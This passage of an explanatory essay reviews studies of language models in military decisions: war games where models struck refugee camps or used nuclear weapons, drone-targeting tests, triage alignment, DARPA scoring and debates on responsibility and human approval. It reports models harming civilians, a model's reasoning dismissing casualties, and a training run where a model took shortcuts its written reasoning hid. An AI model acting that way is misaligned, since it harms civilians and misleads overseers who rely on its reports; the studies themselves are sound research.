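Copies of the same language model might respond differently to the same order, some obeying and others refusing, unlike robots running one ordinary program. A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to follow instructions. To answer a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks a word partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At common settings, the same question can produce "strike" on one run and "wait" on the next.

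Language models don't fit the usual contrast between machines that follow rules and people who judge. Arkin's ethical governor needed a logical formula for every constraint, but a language model can work from a description in plain English. If an officer told it that an enemy mortar team was idle near three civilians and a friendly patrol was two minutes away, it would probably recommend waiting and explain why. If the officer said instead that the mortar was shelling a crowded shelter, the recommendation might well change without any new programming.

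However, an instruction in words, such as "Never attack a hospital", is only part of a language model's input. Training makes the model likely to comply, and testers have to measure how likely. The safety filter on the X-62A jet, by contrast, is a constraint, because it takes over the controls whatever the pilot does. The model's explanations need testing too, because it produces them in the same way as the rest of its answer. In the training run that Google described in October 2026, a model went on taking shortcuts that its written reasoning didn't mention.

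### A menu with a refugee camp on it

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would attack civilians when their list of options allowed it. In each run, one model played all six countries in an invented air war. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included peace talks, patrols and sanctions. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

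Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each of three models, setting ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The menu described the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so the models had the kind of facts that a drone's camera often can't supply, and their failures were not errors of recognition. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but a deliberate attack on a refugee camp breaks the rule of distinction however the attacker weighs it.

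Six countries taking up to three actions per turn over 14 turns make at most 252 actions in a run. A program that picked at random would have chosen about 42 civilian strikes in a run of that length, so all three models avoided civilian targets far more than chance. But even Gemini, the most careful model, chose a civilian strike at least once in every 280 actions, which would be an appalling record for an officer.

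Civilian strikes also became more common as the wars went on. They occurred on 2.5 per cent of the first four turns and 25.3 per cent of the last five. In Llama's runs, the figure for the last five turns was 47.3 per cent. A test with only one question per model, about the opening attack, would have missed most of this.

Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half the available actions were strikes. The prompts also gave each country a character. The aggressor, Oceana, was ready "to absorb international backlash", and the instructions setting up each country's role did not mention the laws of war. A model that strikes a refugee camp as Oceana may be acting out a brutal government, which isn't the same as recommending the strike to a real one. No people played the game for comparison.

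Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) reported tests of newer models on a task closer to what a weapon does. The company built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, medics and journalists, and asked models to mark targets in pictures from simulated drones. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. On real satellite images of Minab in Iran, many marked an elementary school next to a military complex. An American strike had hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

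Vals AI was testing whether the models would take part at all, and did not specifically measure their accuracy or their compliance with the law, so "often" is not an error rate. But another of its tests suggests that better recognition wouldn't always help. In that test, models reported whether people were visible below a drone, and strikes followed positive reports. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was shown the aftermath of a strike, it noted in its reasoning that this looked like "a scene with casualties", added "that's fine, just report", and still reported people below.

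### Crisis games and nuclear weapons

Most experiments with language models in military settings concern national leaders in a crisis, not weapons. These experiments are useful here because they test whether a model's stated considerations affect what it does.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. The written discussions contained little real interaction between the players, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences. The models therefore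 agreed in part with the experts as a group, but didn't reproduce how particular experts would have decided.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice in advance. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more drastic one to imitate accidents and unauthorised attacks.

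Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

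When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75 per cent of its matches. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, testers who saw only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 restrained.

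The models' written reasoning often included the right considerations. In a single turn, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 described one of its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater" when it chose an option called Expanded Nuclear Campaign. A person can also name a risk and then take it, but an officer who reads such an explanation could easily overestimate how much the risk influenced the model's choice.

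The game's setup probably explains some of the aggression. Every game ended with a winner, and no real cities were at risk. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, so the models were partly playing assigned characters.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often when asked single questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

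Some of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting games instead of answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, would use them in about 26 per cent of such games (1 − 0.981¹⁶), still far below 64 per cent. The models were different versions, but the rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent, the earlier moves and the pressure to win, which a single question leaves out.

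### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues also ran each escalation prompt five times to test consistency. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The team shuffled the order of the options each time, but models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the list, so the shuffling probably explains little of the variation.

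Agreement across five runs is a demanding test. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would give it in all five runs on only 44 per cent of prompts (0.85⁵). So the result is compatible with models that usually give the same answer. But a model that gives a different answer about one time in seven, on the same facts, would be a worrying adviser in a nuclear crisis.

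Lowering the temperature would make the answers more uniform. If a model recommends a threat in 60 per cent of runs and the use of force in 40 per cent, a setting that always picks the most likely answer would produce a threat every time. The two options would still be close in probability, but the officer would no longer see that, and a small change in wording could switch the recommendation to force.

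Wording matters even when the situation stays the same. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five older models answer in their own words, and found that the answers differed in meaning and not only in phrasing. Some newer models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*

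Some variation in the models' answers is reasonable. Models in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Nuclear powers have different policies, and the models sometimes cited them, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A good human adviser would take these policies into account too. But policy differences cannot justify variation when the country and every other fact are identical.

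### What a game can show about a fielded system

These experiments tested general-purpose models, mostly with instructions the researchers wrote, rather than military systems. A system that an armed force has bought may have extra training, access to secret documents, restricted options and a person who reads its advice, and any of these could make it behave better or worse. Armed forces also want language models mainly to help staff with planning rather than to guide missiles.

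The experiments are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. If a vendor claims that its model would never choose to attack a hospital, one such choice in a simulation refutes the claim for that set-up, and the vendor has to show how the fielded version differs. A simulation without failures is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when conditions change. GPT-5.2's restraint, for example, disappeared when the scenario included a deadline.

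Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. Under identical conditions, Llama 3.1 attacked civilian targets in four times as many runs as Gemini 2.5. Offering the models fewer strike options would probably have lowered both figures, but the gap is good evidence that the choice of model matters. Drinkall concludes that buying a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The setting mattered much less, as attacks on civilian targets were about equally common in all three regions.

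### In the Moment: which expert to match

In 2022, DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to study decisions on which experts disagree. It chose medical triage, the sorting of casualties when there are too many to treat at once. The agency planned to show triage professionals decisions made by people and by algorithms, without saying which were which, and then ask which decision-makers they would trust to do triage.

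*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of triage scenarios for testing language models. The team drew on earlier research and interviews with triage experts to identify six attributes that vary between decision-makers: focus on protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for a patient already in treatment, utilitarianism, and moral desert, which means giving weight to what people deserve. In each scenario, labels mark the choices that someone high or low in an attribute would make. The researchers give the model a target, such as high risk aversion, and check whether it picks the choice with the matching label.

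*ALIGN* (2025) presents software for comparing such decision-makers. In one example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. When a model had no target, it treated the thief first because of the injuries. When its target was high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

The example shows that a few words can change whom a model treats first. The programme counts the second answer as a success because it matches the target. In war, though, the same preference could be illegal. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, whichever side the wounded fought on. A medic who treated a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy would break that rule, and so would a machine that made the same choice.

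Someone therefore has to decide which experts a model should imitate, and on which attributes. This choice is easier for risk aversion, where a cautious surgeon and a bold one may both be acting properly, than for moral desert. A model that matches a person's profile may still decide differently from that person in the field, because the scenarios mostly test one attribute at a time, while a real medic weighs several at once, along with the noise, the remaining supplies and the time until the next helicopter.

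### ASIMOV: a score for ethical difficulty

DARPA's other attempt, called ASIMOV after the science-fiction writer, deals directly with autonomous weapons but does not build them. According to the programme's own description, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, it aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Its standard is "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the work.

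DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reported that the work was planned in two phases over 24 months. If it began when DARPA announced the contracts, it should finish around the end of 2026.

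The software company Kitware leads one of the seven teams under a $3.9 million contract (Kitware, 2024). Members of that team published a working version of their test in May 2026. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts with the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each item gets a difficulty from 0 to 100 and a pass or a fail.

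Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter whose program searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. Across 215 configurations, they varied the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone told civilians from enemies well and usually completed its mission. It was bad at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier configurations. They conclude that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

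This result is useful because it shows that the drone could identify bystanders but did not take enough account of them when deciding to mark a target. The drone would have passed a test of recognition alone, and engineers who knew only that it sometimes endangered civilians might have spent a year improving the camera.

A commander who looked only at a drone's score could mistake a worse performance for a better one, because the score leaves out failed checks. Suppose a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. Its score is the lowest of these, 30, and its confidence is 100 per cent. If it fails the easiest check on the next run and passes the other two, its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to 67 per cent.

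"Ethical difficulty" can also mean something narrower than the term suggests. In the published example, which concerns spotting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude, which determine how hard it is to see. Deciding whether to bomb an idle mortar with three civilians beside it is hard even at noon on a clear day, and a measure based on visibility would miss that. The configurations with more civilians come closer to capturing this kind of difficulty, but somebody still had to decide how near a target may be to a bystander.

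Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose scoring law and ethics separately. A number describes legal compliance. Zero means that the planned use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. A letter can then record something the law doesn't demand, such as A for deliberately minimising civilian harm. The method, which DARPA also funded, sensibly leaves the baseline to a lawyer, but this means that the number records a human legal judgement instead of replacing it.

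### Training on reasons instead of rules

Developers can also try to improve a model's judgement before anyone tests it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses to train them. The constitution mostly explains why the models should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The idea is that a model that has learned the reason for a rule may cope better with a case the rule doesn't cover, just as a soldier who understands why medics are protected might.

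Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training them on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits. In December, however, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

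None of this work involved weapons. A military model given an explanation of why civilians are protected might apply it to situations that nobody listed, but it might do so only in written dilemmas. An armed force would therefore have to test the model in the situations where it meant to use it.

### Three kinds of match

Researchers have used at least three standards to assess whether a machine "matches" human judgement: agreement with experts, agreement with the law, and consistency. A system can do well on one and badly on another.

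Consistency is the easiest quality to achieve, because a program can be perfectly consistent by always recommending a nuclear strike. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Claude never chose nuclear use, though its runs agreed on only 47 per cent of prompts.

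A machine that agrees with experts can still conflict with the law, as the triage example shows, and it can repeat the experts' mistakes. The crew of the Vincennes were trained professionals, and a machine that matched their judgement would also have shot down the airliner. When experts disagree, a machine can't match all of them.

Agreement with the law matters most for civilians, and a test can measure it well where the law is clear, as it is for a refugee camp. The law gives much less guidance on proportionality. Where reasonable commanders could differ over a strike, a model that approves it on one run and rejects it on the next may have stayed within the law both times. Two human commanders might also disagree, but each would have settled on an answer and could be asked to defend it, while the model's answer would have depended on a random number.

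## Reasons and responsibility: whose decision it is when a program attacks

Engineers can remove the randomness from a language model, and training may one day make its decisions match those of the best officers. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to use a weapon that fired and held fire exactly as a good soldier would, because it also matters why someone kills and whether anyone can answer for the killing.

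### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who also hold that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, imagine a racist who hates the people of a neighbouring country and would like to kill them, but in peacetime he would go to prison for it. When the neighbour invades, he joins the army and kills dozens of enemy soldiers. He always obeys the laws of war, but he kills them because of their ethnicity. Each killing helps to repel an unjust attack, but if the army could send someone else, it surely should.

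Some argue that killing in war is fully justified only when the killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting people from attack. They add that a machine cannot act for reasons at all, so something is wrong with its killing even when it hits the right target.

Whether a machine can act for a reason depends on what acting for a reason means. On one common account, a desire and a belief together cause the action. For example, someone wants to stop the shelling of a town, believes a certain gunner is doing it, and shoots the gunner. On another account, the person has to treat some fact as counting in favour of the action. Purves and his colleagues think a machine doesn't act for a reason on either account, however good its decisions are.

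They don't regard the objection as decisive. An ordinary landmine doesn't choose its victims, while a smart one that could tell soldiers from children would choose them without having any reasons. Their argument therefore counts against the smart mine but not the ordinary one. They accept this, but add that the smart mine would be better at sparing civilians, which could outweigh the objection. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 50, the lives saved would presumably outweigh the objection, but they might not if the weapons would kill 99.

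If Lundgren and Wood are right that machines only execute processes, the reasons behind a killing by an autonomous weapon are those of the people who designed and launched it. A missile has no reasons of its own either, and few people think it needs any. Purves and his colleagues can answer that a person with reasons chose the missile's target, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. But the autonomous weapon does so by applying a target description that people wrote, in a place where people sent it.

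Another reply to the argument compares machines with real soldiers. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Many of the men at My Lai wanted revenge, a motive no machine would have had. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument.

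The racist soldier shows that bad reasons matter, but a weapon has no reasons at all, which may not be as bad. Purves and his colleagues therefore add a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by any moral consideration. Many people would feel uneasy about sending him to war too. But they may be uneasy because they fear what he would do when nobody was enforcing the rules, a risk the example is supposed to exclude.

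### What the victims are owed

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, was more concerned with the people the machine kills. In a 2013 UN report, he assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He then asked whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be inherently wrong. If so, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them. This is stricter than the right-reasons objection, which saving enough lives can outweigh.

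Heyns thought that a human being has to make the decision to kill and take moral responsibility for each death. He pointed out that sport uses machines as line judges, but courts don't use them to pass judgement, and that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, similarly argues from the human rights to life and due process that nobody may let a machine initiate lethal force unless people have determined "in each and every case" that the force is legitimate.

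Human Rights Watch bases its objection on dignity, arguing that a machine can't understand or respect the value of the life it takes. An ICRC expert said autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

People in danger may care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. Suppose 1,000 villagers live near a battlefield, where soldiers would kill ten of them by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill six. Nobody knows in advance who will die, so each villager faces a 1 per cent risk from the soldiers or a 0.6 per cent risk from the machines. Most would presumably choose the machines, and it would be odd to overrule them for the sake of their dignity.

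This doesn't help the enemy soldiers whom the weapon kills on purpose. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter to a soldier whether a person or a machine kills him. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. But soldiers have fought among mines and booby traps for well over a century, and it isn't clear when they would have agreed to be attacked by those devices but not by autonomous weapons.

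Amanda Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also violate human dignity, and advises critics of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone. A howitzer crew doesn't consider each person its shells might hit. If dignity requires someone to do so, it rules out most artillery fire and bombing as well as autonomous weapons, a conclusion that some pacifists but few governments would welcome.

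### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody ordered the attack. A human pilot who did this would stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial in this case.

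The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they could have predicted its actions, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander accepted a risk by launching it, as an officer does when ordering long-range artillery fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in such a way that people would owe it an apology for punishing it if it turned out to be innocent.

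Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. An army that doesn't accept this treats its enemies "like vermin", and the families of the dead can't find out who killed them or why. He concludes that using a machine would be unethical if no one could fairly answer for the deaths it caused.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that form their own aims. He considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the same is true of Phalanx or a drone with a fixed recogniser.

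Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that there is a responsibility gap even for advanced machines. If a weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility for what it does, and people may wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight. If it isn't, responsibility falls on everyone who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard worries that talk of a gap gives designers and commanders an excuse not to examine their own conduct.

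His longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), uses the same reasoning against Purves and his colleagues. It argues that they, like Sparrow, assume a machine can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them, an idea he considers incoherent.

Sparrow's best answer to this is a comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions that the officer who sent him doesn't fully control, but the child isn't fully responsible for them. So something can make decisions without being a full moral agent. However, people still hold someone responsible when child soldiers commit a massacre. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader who had recruited children and used them to fight. A commander who launched a weapon as unpredictable as Sparrow's aircraft would deserve blame for a similar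 reason, whatever the weapon then did.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That person would have a strong reason to insist on good testing. But agreeing in advance can't make someone guilty of what they could not have foreseen, and a government might simply look for an officer willing to take the blame.

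In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) would instead divide responsibility among the weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors. This better describes cases like the Tornado shootdown, in which programmers, trainers and commanders all contributed to the crew's mistake. But when enough people share the blame, courts may not punish any of them.

### A category instead of a victim

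The Zaporizhzhia strike is a real case for testing these views. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the three deaths, since the drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This implies that people can't be responsible for an outcome they didn't choose and couldn't foresee.

The operators could foresee that sending explosives to a city gas station might kill people, whether the drone reached the tanks or hit a building on the way. They couldn't have known that Tetiana Bubynets would be sheltering beside that wall, but this doesn't excuse them, just as a gunner who shells a town isn't excused by not knowing who is there. If the Ukrainian account is correct, the operators had also chosen a civilian object as the target. On Robillard's test they are clearly responsible, so this strike is poor evidence for a responsibility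 gap.

A better candidate would be a case in which a well-tested weapon, sent against a lawful target in a nearly empty area, kills a civilian anyway. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a one-in-500 chance of attacking the wrong thing. An operator who launches one drone can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. The general who orders all 1,000 launches should expect about two wrongful strikes, and has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). By ordering the launches, the general decided that about two failures were acceptable, although nobody could have predicted which drones would fail.

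Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the important moral question is whether the weapon imposes a tolerable risk, not who is responsible. Their approach is sensible, since societies already judge bridges and medicines this way. But people near a battlefield, unlike those who cross a bridge, get no benefit from the risk and have no say in setting it.

Criminal law is less flexible than moral blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law generally requires intent, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Jamming makes this worse, because investigators may never learn what the drone detected. He proposes imposing duties on states that use unpredictable weapons and making the manufacturers liable. Heyns suggested putting a recorder on every weapon and requiring a review of the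 footage after each lethal use. That would help a good deal if the recorder survived the explosion or sent its data out first.

Prosecutors face much the same problem when humans are careless. A pilot who bombs the wrong house after a hasty check is rarely tried in an international court. Autonomous weapons may cause more such deaths, but the law had difficulty with unintended killing before these weapons existed.

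### Judgement exercised in advance

If people are to answer for what a weapon does, they need to use their judgement while it can still affect the result. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a weapon doesn't have to deliberate about morality if people have already done so and confined it within suitable bounds, as *A case for “killer robots”* explains. For a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, people could do this at five points:

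| Point | What people decide | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The sensors, the training pictures, and what the drone does when unsure | Where armies will use it |
| Target description | The types of vehicle and the threshold | Whether a particular vehicle is carrying wounded |
| Limits of area and time | Where it may search, and for how long | Who will enter the area after launch |
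| Supervision | Whether to stop an attack | Anything at all, if the enemy jams the link |
| Approval | Whether to strike this vehicle | Whatever the system has left off the screen |

Limiting the area and duration of a drone's search can greatly reduce its mistakes without any improvement in the software. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre of a district, and the drone mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets. If it searches ten square kilometres for six hours, it will encounter about 60 civilian vehicles and misidentify 1.2 of them on average. If it searches one square kilometre for half an hour, it will encounter half a vehicle on average and misidentify 0.01. The chance of at least one such mistake falls from about 70 per cent to about 1 per cent because a person chose a smaller area and a shorter time, though the drone is also much less likely to find a tank.

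A short time limit also keeps the commander's knowledge current. An officer who studies aerial pictures at noon and launches the drone at ten past knows roughly who is in the area. By evening, a column of refugees may be on the road. Sari's objection also applies here, because the officer still can't assess the particular vehicle the drone will strike.

In practice, approval of each strike often adds less than the earlier decisions do, although it appears to solve this problem because a person considers that vehicle just before the attack.

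### When approval becomes a formality

Sparrow expected armies to give up human approval eventually. Battles were getting faster, and an enemy could jam the link between a weapon and its operator, so a country whose weapons waited for permission would be at a disadvantage. He also saw that requiring approval might not help. A fighter pilot whose computer displays an icon for "enemy" relies on the computer's identification even though the pilot presses the button.

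In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how strong this reliance can be by having students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

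Professional pilots also made such mistakes. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, though their other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to fire in two experiments published in 2024. Participants briefly saw pictures from a simulated drone, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to launch a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

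None of these people were soldiers in a war, and pilots or officers with real lives at stake might be more careful or more hurried. Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, and found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to overtrust it, while those who knew the most were less likely to.

The recogniser flagged 29 of 1,000 objects, and about 20 of those were not targets. If an operator accepts 65 per cent of the mistaken flags, as the students did, 13 of them become strikes. If the operator also approves all nine or ten real targets, 58 per cent of the strikes hit the wrong thing, compared with 68 per cent if the weapon had attacked by itself. The operator spares about seven objects, which is worthwhile but much less protection than people imagine when they hear that a human approves every strike.

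Human review catches few of a program's errors when it is too short. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had flagged as a militant, often checking only that the target was a man. Its sources, anonymous intelligence officers, put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. If the sources are right, the check could catch a woman flagged by mistake but hardly any of the wrongly flagged men.

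Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that language-model agents, which plan their own steps, use tools and remember earlier results, could make human approval even less meaningful. A commander might tell an agent that a hostage is in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would then decide which sensors to use, which reports to rely on, how much certainty to require and when to consult a person. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management system of the American company Anduril, has such an agent at its centre, but expects armed forces to adopt agents for this kind of work because they are well suited to it.

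The officer who approves the strike would then see only what the agent had selected. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the mistake. On this view, a final signature is "little more than window-dressing" when an agent has done all the interpreting, because human judgement matters only if it helps to explain why a particular target was struck.

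Davidovic argues that having people watch the agent instead wouldn't solve this, because it makes too many decisions too quickly for them to follow. They would need another AI system to monitor it, and would end up judging the agent's performance, not the evidence about the target. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends better testing, fixed rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

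Commanders have long relied on staff officers to filter evidence. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out, and can discipline him for hiding it. An agent will also answer if asked, but its answer may not reflect how it made the selection. The comparison with the prosecutor also suggests a remedy. A prosecutor who interviewed the accused would have learned of the alibi, and an officer with a recent picture of the target from a separate source, and ten minutes to look at it, can still catch a mistake. Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the risk from ordinary object recognition.

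### The school at Minab

The United States struck the Minab school, which stood next to a military complex, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault.

AI's role is much less clear. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports based on US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

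Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nothing public establishes one website's headline claim that AI had "likely" caused the bombing.

If people approved the target, as Amodei's account implies, the weapon that attacked the school was not autonomous, but the case is still relevant to human approval. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. But if the file described the school as part of the military complex, even an hour with that file might not have revealed the mistake. To find it, somebody would have had to look at a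 newer picture or listen to a warning.

Outdated data can also lead to deadly mistakes when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong and out-of-date databases did not show the embassy's new address. Several people had reviewed the target. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is unclear whether Minab was a similar failure or one that AI made more likely.

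### The American directive

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, which Davidovic cites in April 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the mission, and the judgement may come before launch. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does.

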